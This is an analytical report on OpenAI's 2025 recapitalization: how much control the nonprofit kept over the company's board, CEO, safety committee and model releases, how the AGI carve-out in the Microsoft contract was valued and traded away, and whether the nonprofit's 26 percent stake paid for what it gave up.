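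The change received little attention until May 2026, when David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and an expert witness for Musk, described it in a report for the *Musk v. Altman* trial. Drecksler (2026) summarized his analysis in *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire*.

At the time of the trial, the higher threshold did not reduce the number of supporters Altman needed to survive. The company had seven voting directors, six of whom were not employees. Removing him required four of those six votes, which is both two-thirds and a simple majority, so he needed three of the six on his side. Drecksler puts the number at two, which seems to count Altman's own vote, although the rule excludes employees. Under the old rule, five of the nonprofit's eight directors would have had to vote against Altman, so he would also have needed three supporters besides himself.

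The two-thirds threshold matters more on a larger board. OpenAI added two people to both boards in July 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). If nobody left, the company then had eight non-employee directors. Two-thirds of eight is six, one more than a simple majority.

The two-thirds rule alone would not have prevented Altman's dismissal in 2023 either. Three of the six directors were not employees, and all three voted to dismiss him, one more than the rule would have required.

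The more important change is that the company's board now decides whether to dismiss the chief executive. Its directors, unlike the nonprofit's, must also weigh stockholders' interests, except in decisions about safety and security. In 2023 the nonprofit's board said it dismissed Altman because he had not been candid with it. A board that gave this reason today would have to decide whether a chief executive's dishonesty was a safety issue. If it was not, the directors would have to consider the billions of dollars that investors might lose.

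According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer testified that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important job of a nonprofit's board, and that the board may properly dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. He was answering questions from Musk's lawyer based on Musk's version of events, but this general point does not depend on it. By Schizer's standard, the nonprofit's board has handed one of its main jobs to another board.

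The nonprofit can still remove a chief executive indirectly, by replacing the company's directors with people who will do it. Whitehead's *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future* therefore treats power over the directors as power over the chief executive. But this adds a step, which gives staff and investors more time to organize against the removal, and in 2023 they needed only five days to reverse one.

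### Decisions that need the nonprofit's approval

As general partner, the nonprofit's subsidiary could give the company orders. The nonprofit now has a list of decisions that it can veto. Under the MOU, the company needs the nonprofit's written approval to:

1. amend its corporate governance guidelines;
2. change the article of its certificate that states its mission;
3. agree to a sale of the company or of its material assets, taken as a whole;
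4. issue more Class N stock;
5. create or issue other stock that can vote in the election of directors, with an exception for Class B common stock, which the company can use to pay for acquisitions;
6. change its certificate or bylaws in a way that harms the holder of Class N stock disproportionately.

Most of these vetoes protect the nonprofit's other powers. Without the fourth and fifth, the company could create another class of stock and let its holders choose directors too. Without the sixth, it could rewrite the rights attached to the nonprofit's own stock. Only the third covers business deals, and it applies only to very large ones.

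The list leaves out nearly everything a company does day to day. The nonprofit has no veto over budgets, prices, hiring, executive pay, lobbying or ordinary commercial contracts. Before October 2025 it could have intervened in any of these. It could also have ordered the company to do something, such as publish a piece of research, which a veto does not allow.

The nonprofit's directors can waive most of these protections, so the attorneys general required the nonprofit to give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a material reduction in the Class N rights. It must give the same notice before either organization moves its headquarters out of California. The notice must include all material facts, and an incomplete notice does not count as filed. The attorney general can also hire experts to review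 these changes at the nonprofit's expense.

The 21 days' notice gives the attorney general's office time to ask a court to stop a deal before it closes, which is usually much easier than undoing it later. His objection alone cannot block the deal. Ending the MOU requires written consent from both sides, so the nonprofit cannot cancel it on its own.

### The duty to consider only the mission

The certificate requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide "safety and security issues." They follow a less strict rule on all other issues. Both attorneys general made the mission-only rule a condition of letting the recapitalization proceed.

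Where it applies, this rule is at least as strict as the old one. The company's previous operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit, but managers could still consider profit when the mission didn't favor either option. The new rule bars directors from considering stockholders' interests at all. If delaying a model by three months would make it slightly safer and cost the company $2 billion, the directors could not count the $2 billion as a loss to investors. They could presumably consider whether the company needed the money to pursue its mission, so commercial arguments could still affect the decision.

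The certificate does not define "safety and security", as Aguilar and Bracy note. The rule clearly covers a decision to shorten the safety tests on a new model and clearly excludes a rise in the price of a subscription. Lobbying against a safety law is harder to classify. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, because the company's commercial interests may conflict with its mission in lobbying too. The MOU makes clear that the rule covers everything the SSC does. But if the company treats a decision as purely commercial, its directors can weigh profit, and the SSC may never see the decision.

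On everything else, the directors balance stockholders' interests against the mission and the interests of people the company affects. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies the governance of nonprofits and social enterprises, writes in *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (The Conversation) that a PBC's board decides how to weigh these interests. According to Obsolete, legal scholars could not find a case in which a court had held a Delaware PBC liable for failing to pursue its mission.

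The company also had to adopt the OpenAI Charter as the principles by which it pursues its mission. The Charter includes a promise to stop competing with a safer rival in some circumstances. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got", but it has less legal force than before. The old operating agreement put the Charter's principles ahead of profit. The new certificate leaves out the promise to stop competing, so Not For Private Gain concluded that the promise does not legally bind the company.

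### The Safety and Security Committee

The SSC is a committee of the nonprofit's board and can stop the company from releasing a model. It existed before the recapitalization, and the board had set out its powers in a written resolution of 15 September 2024. The attorneys general required it to stay with the nonprofit.

The MOU gives the committee an "effective approval right" over what the company does about safety and security. The committee can demand further safety measures or halt a release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. Its oversight also covers model development, so in principle it can step in while a model is still in training.

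The nonprofit used to manage the company and could tell it to stop, but the committee's right to approve model releases now comes from a contract between the nonprofit and the company. If the company released a model without approval, the nonprofit could sue for breach or replace the directors, but the model could do harm long before either remedy took effect. The nonprofit must notify California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority.

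OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the 2024 resolution, so outsiders can't check what the approval right covers. The attorney general's office can, because the MOU required OpenAI to give him the contract.

The committee's chair, currently Zico Kolter, must be a director of the nonprofit who does not sit on the company's board. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives everything that its directors regularly see, plus any further information they get about safety and security. He therefore depends on what the company's managers tell its directors. Not For Private Gain argued that part-time directors could not realistically oversee thousands of employees by themselves, and called for the committee to have full-time staff and outside experts. Kolter later testified that the committee had formally asked for two delays, so the power has had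 some practical effect.

### Access to research and staff

An agreement with the company also gives the nonprofit a right to use the company's research, intellectual property, AI models and employees without paying. The nonprofit can ask for whatever it reasonably needs for its mission, and its board decides if the two sides disagree over what that is. The company cannot end the agreement without the nonprofit's written consent.

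Access to the company's computing power and staff could be worth a lot of money. A nonprofit that wanted to test AI systems for dangerous abilities might otherwise have to pay for computing time and compete with AI companies for researchers. The access also makes the safety powers more useful, because the SSC could ask the company's own engineers to examine a model.

It is still weaker than what the nonprofit had before, when it controlled the company and could decide who else used the technology. Obsolete inferred from OpenAI's letter in May that the nonprofit would only have a licence to the technology, much like a commercial partner. Any arrangement for sharing advanced research must also preserve the value of the intellectual property. The company could cite this condition if the nonprofit wanted to publish a valuable discovery or share it with a rival.

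### The original rights and their 2025 forms

The table compares the nonprofit's powers before and after the recapitalization. "Narrowed" means the nonprofit can still use a power, but in fewer cases, less directly or no longer alone.

| Original right | Form since October 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing who runs the company | Only the nonprofit appoints the company's directors | Kept |
| Removing the people who run it | The nonprofit can remove directors, but so can two-thirds of stockholders, up to a third of the board in twelve months | Narrowed |
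| Dismissing the chief executive | Two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors decide; the nonprofit can act only by replacing them | Narrowed |
| Directing operations | Approval needed for six matters, but no power to give orders | Lost, except for the vetoes |
| Stopping a dangerous release | The SSC can require safety measures or halt a release | Kept, now by contract |
| Putting the mission before profit | Directors consider only the mission on safety and security, and balance it against profit on everything else | Narrowed |
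| Using and sharing the company's technology | Free access to what the nonprofit reasonably needs, but no power to decide who else gets it | Narrowed |
| Governing AGI | No separate right; the SSC's powers and the power over directors still apply | Lost as a separate right |

The nonprofit kept most of its power over safety but lost most of its power over business. That loss matters because the nonprofit's mission is to make AGI benefit all of humanity, and a company can fail at that without endangering anyone. If its mission were only to prevent catastrophes, the loss would be fairly small.

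Suppose the company builds an AI model that is very good at designing drugs and has no dangerous uses. A pharmaceutical firm offers $5 billion for exclusive use. Letting every laboratory use the model would earn the company only $1 billion, but many more patients would benefit.

Before October 2025 the nonprofit's directors could have rejected the exclusive deal themselves. They had a duty to choose open access if they thought it served the mission better, and investors had agreed in advance to bear the $4 billion loss.

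Under the new rules, the company's directors can lawfully choose either option. They must balance the extra $4 billion against the mission and the interests of patients, and a court would be unlikely to question a reasonable balance. The SSC has no say, because the model is safe. The deal probably doesn't need the nonprofit's approval either, since one model is a small part of the company's assets.

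The nonprofit could still threaten to replace the directors. Its own directors owe their duties to the mission, so they would have to consider whether the deal was bad enough to justify this. But replacing a board over one contract would be drastic, and the new directors would have the same duty to balance as the old ones, so they could reject the deal but would not have to.

The nonprofit's stock gives it a reason not to interfere. It owns 26 percent of the company, so its share of the extra $4 billion would be about $1 billion, which it could spend on medical research. Its directors might sincerely decide that the exclusive deal was better for humanity. Not For Private Gain similarly warned that the nonprofit's warrant, which requires a tenfold rise in the share price, could encourage the SSC to favour speed when caution would be better for the public.

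### Whether overlapping boards empty the control

When the recapitalization closed, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The people who approve a deal as company directors therefore also decide, as nonprofit directors, whether to remove themselves for approving it. Not For Private Gain argued that if most of them are loyal mainly to the company, the nonprofit's power to hire and fire directors is "effectively meaningless".

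Under the old structure, the nonprofit's board managed the company itself. Shared directors were not a problem because there was no second board with a duty to stockholders. The recapitalization created that second board, with the same people on it.

An anonymous former employee who had signed the 2023 letter supporting Altman told Obsolete that the nonprofit's board had "a supermajority of Sam loyalists". Transformer also wrote that the directors largely defer to Altman, and Whitehead noted that many of them joined after he returned.

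If the critics are right, the Class N stock may protect the directors more than it restrains them. Large stockholders such as Microsoft cannot choose any directors. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the nonprofit's powers would then mainly strengthen the directors against the company's largest investors. A defence against takeovers would be expected to have this effect, and OpenAI considered using special voting rights for that purpose in February 2025.

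To limit the overlap, the attorneys general required at least one more of the nonprofit's directors to serve only on its board within a year of the recapitalization. Directors who sit on both boards must also take annual training on their separate duties, provided by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. Neither measure changes the majority, since a nonprofit board of eight with two independent directors would still have six who also sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI had not yet named the second independent director as of September 2026.

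Anthropic divides these roles differently. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an independent trust can appoint a majority of its directors, while the company's founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. OpenAI's nonprofit has a formally stronger power, since it can appoint every director, but the people who use that power are mostly the directors themselves.

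There is a good case that the nonprofit's control is still real, because legal powers outlast the directors who hold them. After the announcement in May 2025, Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) observed that a future nonprofit board could in theory dismiss the company's leaders again if they strayed from the mission, though it doubted that this would happen. Under the December 2024 plan, no future board could have done so. Verfassungsblog (2026) describes the 2023 dismissal as a stress test that the structure failed. But that board failed because staff and investors resisted it, and they would have resisted a board with no overlap too.

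Despite the overlap, directors acting for the nonprofit must still serve its mission, and an attorney general can take them to court if they don't. According to Not For Private Gain, the attorneys general could intervene if the nonprofit kept directors who undermined the mission, or if the SSC let the company release a dangerous model for commercial reasons. The original plan would have left it to stockholders to enforce the company's mission, and they have the least reason to sue when the company puts profit first.

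The attorneys general now have authority over less of the company's business, because the nonprofit controls less of it, but they have more regular contact with OpenAI. California's office can meet the company's senior managers every quarter and members of a committee of the nonprofit's board twice a year. It can also enforce promises in the MOU, such as the company's annual public report on its mission, without proving that a director was disloyal. Bonta had conditioned his decision not to object on these promises about control and on the deal's financial fairness to the nonprofit.

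Disloyalty is much harder to prove, because courts defer to charities' directors under *Oberly v. Kirby*. If the SSC approved a model that later caused harm, an attorney general would probably have to show that its members had considered profits or had not really considered the danger. The members could reply that they had judged the risk honestly and been wrong. Not For Private Gain therefore proposed that the attorneys general require the committee to record its reasons in writing at the time of each important decision.

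## June to October 2025: what the AGI carve-out was worth and what replaced it

The nonprofit lost its separate right to govern AGI when the company signed a new contract with Microsoft that included AGI in Microsoft's licence. The company agreed to this while seeking Microsoft's consent to the recapitalization. Whether it made a good exchange depends partly on what the carve-out was worth.

### The carve-out as an option

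The carve-out worked much like an option, which is a right to do something before a set date with no obligation to do it. The nonprofit's board could declare AGI and exclude Microsoft, but it didn't have to, and the right would have lost most of its purpose once Microsoft's licence expired in 2030.

Traders usually price an option from the market price of whatever it lets them buy or sell. AGI has no market price, so any estimate has to combine several guesses:

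value to the company = p × q × V

value to the nonprofit = s × p × q × V

Here p is the chance that AGI arrives before the licence ends, and q is the chance that a declaration survives Microsoft's challenge. V is what the company would gain if Microsoft lost access, and s is the nonprofit's share of the company's value.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that p is 20 percent, q is 50 percent and V is $200 billion:

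0.2 × 0.5 × $200 billion = $20 billion

A nonprofit with 26 percent of the company would own $5.2 billion of that.

The $200 billion could represent $40 billion a year for five years, from 2026 through 2030. If AGI arrived at the start of 2030, it would still count towards p, but Microsoft would lose only one year of access, so V would fall to $40 billion. The calculation also assumes that the board would declare AGI as soon as it could and that a dollar in 2030 is worth the same as a dollar today.

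### Which input matters most

Doubling any input doubles the value to the nonprofit, so the input that matters most is the one with the widest plausible range. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their values from the example. The ranges are illustrative too.

| Input | Range | Value to the company | Value to the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI before the licence ends (p) | 5% to 50% | $5 billion to $50 billion | $1.3 billion to $13 billion |
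| Chance that a declaration survives (q) | 25% to 90% | $10 billion to $36 billion | $2.6 billion to $9.4 billion |
| Gain from Microsoft's lost access (V) | $40 billion to $1 trillion | $4 billion to $100 billion | $1 billion to $26 billion |
| Nonprofit's share (s) | 2% to 100% | $20 billion | $0.4 billion to $20 billion |

The chance of AGI depended on who was defining it. According to The Decoder, Nadella had suggested that the real test would be the world economy growing by 10 percent a year, about three times its usual rate. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's executives considered a much easier test, under which they would declare AGI when they released a coding agent that could outperform an advanced human programmer. An easy test raises p by making an early declaration more likely, but it lowers q by giving Microsoft a better case in court, so the two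 together are less uncertain than the table suggests.

Futurism reported that some Microsoft executives thought the clause was "arbitrary and unenforceable" and had agreed to it in 2019 only because Microsoft was so far behind in AI. If they were right, q was close to zero and the carve-out was worth almost nothing. But Microsoft then spent months negotiating to remove the clause, which suggests its leaders saw a real risk of losing a lawsuit over it. They may have wanted to avoid a long lawsuit even if they expected to win.

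Microsoft's past income from OpenAI is a poor guide to V. In recorded testimony played to jurors at the *Musk v. Altman* trial, Michael Wetter, who works on corporate development at Microsoft, said the company had collected about $9.5 billion in revenue through its relationship with OpenAI (Quartz, 2026). The example assumes that AGI would be worth more than 20 times that amount in profit. That multiple would be absurd for an ordinary software licence, but AGI as OpenAI defines it could do most paid work.

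Microsoft might also have lost less than the contract implied. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported from Nadella's testimony that Microsoft had the right to place 20 of its own employees at OpenAI. Even if a declaration had taken away Microsoft's right to use a new model, those employees would still have known how OpenAI built it, which would have helped Microsoft catch up sooner. The contract might have restricted what Microsoft could do with that knowledge, though.

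The nonprofit's own share has the widest range. It received its 26 percent stake in the recapitalization, so that figure is the wrong one for valuing the carve-out before then. Not For Private Gain cites 2023 reporting that put the nonprofit's equity at about 2 percent, but the nonprofit's claim to returns above the caps would have raised its share of any further gain to 100 percent once every investor had reached their cap.

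This makes it misleading to multiply averages. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that shutting Microsoft out is worth $100 billion and the nonprofit gets 2 percent of it. There is a 10 percent chance that it is worth $1.1 trillion, investors have all reached their caps, and the nonprofit gets everything. The average gain is still $200 billion and the nonprofit's average share is 11.8 percent, so the formula gives $2.4 billion. Working out the two cases separately gives a much higher figure:

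0.2 × 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.02 × $100 billion + 0.1 × $1.1 trillion) = $11.2 billion

Nearly all of this value comes from the 10 percent chance of enormous profits. An appraiser who considered only the most likely outcome would have put the carve-out's value to the nonprofit at $200 million.

### What the threat was worth

The formula includes only what the company would gain by actually excluding Microsoft. A party can also profit from a threat it never carries out, because the other side will pay to remove it.

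Suppose OpenAI and Microsoft negotiate a deal that gives each side what it would have had without one, plus half of whatever the deal adds. If the carve-out makes OpenAI's position without a deal $20 billion better and Microsoft's $20 billion worse, the terms move by $20 billion in OpenAI's favour.

Now suppose that a declaration would also disrupt Microsoft's products and drive away its customers, at an expected cost of $10 billion. The company gains nothing directly from this damage, but Microsoft's position without a deal is now $30 billion worse. The terms move by half of the combined $50 billion, or $25 billion. The extra $5 billion comes entirely from the company's ability to threaten harm.

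Selling the carve-out to Microsoft for cash would have been difficult, partly because declaring AGI would mostly have moved profits from Microsoft to OpenAI's other owners. OpenAI's leaders also thought AGI was close and would have wanted a high price, while Nadella was sceptical and had less reason to pay one. But Microsoft's main worry was that OpenAI would declare AGI in bad faith, which it could do however far away real AGI was.

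### Keeping AGI off the market

The formula also leaves out the use of the carve-out most relevant to the nonprofit's purpose. The board might have decided that nobody should sell an AGI system, or that only certain users, such as hospitals or safety researchers, should have it.

Controlling OpenAI was not enough for the board to keep a dangerous model off the market. If the board had stopped OpenAI from releasing the model but Microsoft had a licence to sell it, the public might have been no safer.

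In the example, the decision could be right for the mission even if V were zero or negative. Not For Private Gain wrote that the exclusion had left open the possibility of not commercializing AGI at all, and called the end of the nonprofit's right to govern AGI "a poignant loss".

### The negotiation with Microsoft

Microsoft had good reason to fear losing access. It had invested more than $13 billion and given OpenAI scarce computing power that Microsoft's own AI teams could have used. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that this created "a massive dependency on OpenAI". In an internal email in April 2022, he had written that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM's personal computers ran on Microsoft's software, and Microsoft became the more powerful company.

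OpenAI had an equally pressing need. It required Microsoft's approval to turn the company into a public benefit corporation (Varghese and Babu, 2025, *Microsoft prepared to abandon high-stakes talks with OpenAI, FT reports*). SoftBank had made part of its investment conditional on a restructuring by the end of the year. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Talks Deeper Tech Collaboration as OpenAI Eyes Google, Oracle Backing* put that part at $20 billion, twice the amount in other reports.

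In May 2025, The Irish Times (2025) reported that Microsoft was willing to give up some of its equity in the restructured company in return for access to technology developed after 2030. The report did not say how much equity, so it does not give a price for that access. At the valuation OpenAI used that October, each percentage point was worth about $5 billion, so an offer of four points, for example, would have valued the access at $20 billion.

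Microsoft's final stake doesn't reveal the number either. Microsoft ended up with about 27 percent, compared with 32.5 percent excluding the effect of OpenAI's recent funding rounds. OpenAI attributed the difference to dilution by new investors in those rounds rather than to a trade for access.

OpenAI also planned to cut the share of its revenue that it paid Microsoft from 20 percent to as little as 10 percent, according to a report cited by Tech Monitor.

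People on OpenAI's side saw the AGI clause as leverage, and a vague definition made it more useful. Wired reported in 2025 that OpenAI had not released an internal research paper that sorted AI systems into five levels of general ability. Some of Wired's sources thought specific claims about each level could have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI. If OpenAI had publicly placed its best model at level two, for example, Microsoft could have cited that in court to challenge a declaration a few months later. OpenAI denied holding the paper back to protect its relationship with Microsoft.

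By June, OpenAI's talks with Microsoft were going badly. OpenAI's executives had considered publicly accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour. Varghese and Babu, citing the Financial Times, wrote that Microsoft was prepared to walk away and rely on its existing contract until 2030. That would have blocked OpenAI's restructuring while Microsoft kept its licence.

That option carried a risk for Microsoft because, under the carve-out, it could rely on the existing contract until 2030 only if OpenAI's board did not declare AGI first. But OpenAI faced a deadline within months, and a contested declaration could have taken years to resolve. The timing therefore favoured Microsoft, even though the board had a power that Microsoft badly wanted to remove.

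In July Altman and Nadella discussed the restructuring at a conference in Sun Valley, Idaho. Bloomberg's *Microsoft nears OpenAI agreement for ongoing tech access* reported that the companies were considering terms that would let Microsoft use OpenAI's latest technology even after AGI. It also called Microsoft the biggest holdout among OpenAI's investors. The companies signed a nonbinding memorandum in September but did not disclose its financial terms, according to Fortune (2025).

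### The terms of 28 October 2025

OpenAI (2025) announced the final agreement on the day it completed the recapitalization. The table compares its main terms with those of the earlier contract. The entries for revenue sharing and for Microsoft's own AGI work under the earlier contract rely on press reports.

| Subject | Earlier terms | Terms of 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding that AGI has arrived | The nonprofit's board declares it | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel verifies it |
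| Models and products | Access through 2030, excluding AGI | Access through 2032, including models built after AGI |
| Research methods | Access to OpenAI's know-how, excluding AGI | Access until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first |
| Revenue sharing | Microsoft receives 20 percent | Sharing lasts until the panel verifies AGI, with payments spread over a longer period |
| Microsoft's own AGI work | Barred until 2030 | Allowed, alone or with partners |
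| Cloud computing | Microsoft has the first right to supply it | OpenAI buys another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gives up its first right |

The licence to models built after AGI removed most of the carve-out's value. In the illustrative example, the company's $20 billion came from selling AGI to customers who would otherwise have bought it from Microsoft. From October 2025 Microsoft could sell to those customers too, even after an undisputed declaration of AGI. The licence requires "appropriate safety guardrails" for these models, but OpenAI did not explain what the guardrails were or who would enforce them.

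The two extra years were valuable too. Suppose Microsoft's yearly profit from OpenAI's technology would be $40 billion if AGI had arrived and $10 billion if it had not, and the chance of AGI was still 20 percent. Its expected profit would be $16 billion a year, or $32 billion over 2031 and 2032. On these made-up numbers, the extension was worth more to Microsoft than the end of the carve-out. Under the earlier contract, OpenAI could have kept those two years to itself or charged Microsoft for a new licence.

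A small part of the carve-out survived for research methods, the confidential techniques that OpenAI uses to develop its models. Microsoft would lose access to these methods once the panel verified AGI. OpenAI's definition of research also includes models that it intends only for research or internal use, so it may have been able to keep an AGI model from Microsoft by never releasing it.

If this reading is right, Not For Private Gain slightly overstated the change when it said that the possibility of not commercializing AGI was gone. OpenAI could still have kept an AGI system entirely to itself, but it could no longer have sold one to hospitals, for example, while denying it to Microsoft. Microsoft could also have learned from the research behind the system until the panel verified AGI.

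In *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, Nolan (2025) reads the terms differently, writing that Microsoft would not get the weights or core architecture of research models at all. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy of the model. On Nolan's reading, OpenAI could keep an unreleased model to itself without waiting for the panel, although Microsoft would still see many of the methods used to build it.

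Microsoft's freedom to pursue AGI matters because the company could now use this research in its own models. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to build AGI before AGI was declared, limits on computing power would apply. But OpenAI described those limits as significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time, so they did little to restrain Microsoft at first. The nonprofit can halt an OpenAI release, but it has no comparable power over a model that Microsoft builds for itself.

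Most of OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business, pays for computing services that OpenAI would have to buy somewhere. That part isn't a payment for rights, though the commitment looks like the largest payment in the agreement. If Microsoft kept 20 percent of the money as profit, the commitment would be worth $50 billion to it. It would cost OpenAI even less, only whatever OpenAI could have saved by buying from someone else.

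### The expert panel

Under the October 2025 terms, a declaration of AGI does not affect Microsoft's rights until the panel agrees. If the panel took a year to decide, Microsoft would keep its research access and revenue share for that year, whereas a year in court under the old terms would have hurt Microsoft.

Nolan called the panel a win for Microsoft, which had reportedly feared that OpenAI would use a high-performing model as an excuse to declare AGI early. The panel could also benefit OpenAI, because Microsoft would find it harder to persuade a judge that a declaration was in bad faith if independent experts had confirmed it. In terms of the formula, the panel may have made a well-founded declaration more likely to survive, but by then much less depended on declaring AGI.

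OpenAI's announcement left out who would choose the experts, how many would have to agree and how long they could take. These details could decide the outcome, because the definition of AGI is loose. A panel of economists might measure whether AI could do most paid work, while computer scientists might care more about whether one system could learn any new task. Experts without a conflict of interest could also be hard to find, because people who know the technology well may work for an AI company or own shares in one.

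The panel also differs from the nonprofit's board in that its only job is to verify whether AGI has arrived. The board had to serve the mission when it used its power, so it could have considered how a declaration would affect the public. It might have waited, for example, if cutting off Microsoft would have disrupted hospitals that used Microsoft's products.

The announcement refers to a declaration by "OpenAI" without specifying whether the nonprofit or the company makes it. This mattered less when one board ran both. If the company's directors now make that decision, the nonprofit has lost even the power to begin the process, though it can still replace those directors.

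A verified declaration would still have been valuable to the company because it would have ended Microsoft's access to research methods, exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and share of revenue. If OpenAI had revenue of $100 billion a year and paid Microsoft 20 percent, verification would have saved it $20 billion a year. The clause had become mainly a way to end payments to Microsoft rather than to decide who could use AGI.

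### What the company and the nonprofit received

The most valuable thing OpenAI got from Microsoft was probably consent to the restructuring. This let OpenAI issue ordinary stock and collect the money that SoftBank, Thrive and other investors had promised if it restructured.

The company also gained more commercial freedom. It can now buy computing from anyone without first offering the contract to Microsoft. It can develop some products with other firms. It can offer those products on any cloud service unless customers reach them through an API, a connection that lets other software use a model. It can sell API access to US national security agencies on any cloud, and it can release the weights of some models publicly. Microsoft has no rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware.

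Zeus Kerravala, a technology analyst, told Nolan that Microsoft had made a major concession by giving up cloud exclusivity but had received more than it gave. He noted that Microsoft had been struggling to supply enough computing anyway. Microsoft also kept its stake, and its returns are no longer capped. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board had projected a return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment, GeekWire reported.

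The stock market's response supports Kerravala's view. Microsoft's shares rose 2 percent on the news, adding nearly $80 billion to its value and taking it past $4 trillion. That gain reflects the whole agreement, including the $250 billion of Azure sales and the end of uncertainty about Microsoft's stake. It is also not adjusted for the wider market's movement that day, as Klick and Sitkoff's estimate for Hershey was. Investors had known since September that a deal was likely, so some of the gain may have come earlier. The rise shows at least that investors did not think Microsoft had overpaid.

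OpenAI's announcement of the Microsoft agreement mentioned no payment to the nonprofit for the carve-out. The benefits went to the company, and the nonprofit shares in them only as a stockholder. If the company had received concessions worth $20 billion for the carve-out, a 26 percent stockholder's share would have been $5.2 billion. That would equal the carve-out's financial value in the example, but it would not compensate the nonprofit for its power to keep AGI off the market, which the company's other owners did not share.

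The nonprofit also lacked people who could have argued for a separate payment. Nadella testified that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026. The nonprofit's directors had a duty to protect its interests, but they were also responsible for a company that urgently needed Microsoft's consent. Each month of bargaining over the carve-out would have put the company's funding at greater risk.

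The jury in *Musk v. Altman* heard little about the 2025 recapitalization, which replaced the carve-out, so the trial was a limited test of whether the nonprofit deserved more. The judge disallowed most questions to Nadella and Taylor about the recapitalization because it happened after Musk sued, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Schizer, Musk's expert, argued that OpenAI had treated the nonprofit unfairly in its transactions with the company and Microsoft. John Coates, a Harvard law professor testifying for OpenAI, replied that some of Schizer's opinions had no quantitative analysis behind them, Piedmont Exedra reported.

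The attorneys general did not preserve the carve-out either. It is in neither the MOU nor Delaware's published list of commitments. Not For Private Gain was disappointed but thought that nonprofit governance of AGI might have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public, so keeping the carve-out would have been a significant concession. Investors in a public company would want assurance that a charity could not suddenly withdraw the company's most valuable product.

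The regulators could have asked for something narrower, such as a right for the nonprofit to approve any further change to the AGI terms. The nonprofit's existing vetoes don't cover ordinary commercial contracts, and the company doesn't have to notify California's attorney general when it changes one. The company and Microsoft were therefore free to remove the rest of the clause, which they did in April 2026.

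## Whether the 26 percent stake paid for either asset

When the recapitalization closed, the nonprofit held 26 percent of the company's stock, worth about $130 billion. In the same deal it gave up its old equity and its above-cap claim, and lost the AGI carve-out and part of its control. Neither the MOU nor Delaware's announcement mentions the size of the stake or what the stock was supposed to pay for.

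### The stake as a sum of four parts

If the stock was the price of everything the nonprofit gave up, it can be written as a sum:

stake received = earlier equity + above-cap claim + control given up + AGI carve-out

Not For Private Gain puts the earlier equity at about 2 percent, based on reporting from 2023. Each percentage point of the company was worth $5 billion in October 2025, so 2 percent comes to $10 billion. That leaves $120 billion of the stake's $130 billion value for the other three parts together.

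The 2 percent figure is old, and later funding rounds may have diluted the stake, but an error of one percentage point would change the remainder by only $5 billion. The nonprofit also received the warrant and free use of the company's research and staff, and their value would add to the $120 billion.

The assumed value of the above-cap claim makes a much bigger difference. The table shows what would be left for control at several values of the claim, with the carve-out valued at $5 billion, roughly the nonprofit's share in the earlier option example. The values in the first column only illustrate the arithmetic and aren't estimates.

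| Assumed value of the above-cap claim | Left for control |
|---|---|
| $50 billion | $65 billion |
| $80 billion | $35 billion |
| $100 billion | $15 billion |
| $115 billion | Nothing |
| $150 billion | Nothing, and the stake is $35 billion too small |

Raising the estimate of the claim from $80 billion to $115 billion, a change equal to 7 percent of the company's value, lowers the implied price of control from $35 billion to zero. Outsiders can't narrow the range much because OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the caps. Not For Private Gain concluded that a full assessment of the stake was impossible without those details.

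Mowshowitz thinks the true figure is far beyond the last row of the table. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, he put the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion even if its new control rights were as strong as the old ones. That implies its old financial interest was worth at least $380 billion, so the stock would not have covered the profit claim, leaving nothing to pay for control. He reasoned that most of OpenAI's expected profits came from scenarios in which it made more than $1 trillion, well past the caps. He left the full calculation to others, so his figure is an informed guess.

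Adding up separate appraisals of the four parts would also overstate what the nonprofit gave up, because control and the carve-out overlap, and the above-cap claim includes some of the carve-out's financial value.

Another way to look for a price is to compare the final deal with the December 2024 plan, which would have left the nonprofit with no more power than any other minority stockholder. Press reports put its stake under that plan at about a quarter of the company. Not For Private Gain, using a later report that valued the stake at $30 billion, estimated it at 9 to 19 percent. Under the final deal, in October 2025, the nonprofit kept a good deal of control and received 26 percent plus a warrant.

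If control had a price in both deals, the nonprofit should have received less stock for selling less of it. For example, if complete control was worth 10 percent of the company and the nonprofit kept half of that control, its stake should have fallen by five percentage points, other things being equal. Instead, it rose by between one and 17 points. The rise could have had other causes, since Musk had made his bid in the meantime, the attorneys general had pressed for better terms, and a more valuable company was more likely to exceed the caps. Still, the comparison gives some reason to doubt that anyone set the percentage by pricing control.

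### If the nonprofit kept control

Altman wrote in May 2025 that the new plan was "not a sale, but a change of structure to something simpler". On this view, the stock replaced the nonprofit's financial interest, and nobody owed the nonprofit anything for control because the nonprofit kept it.

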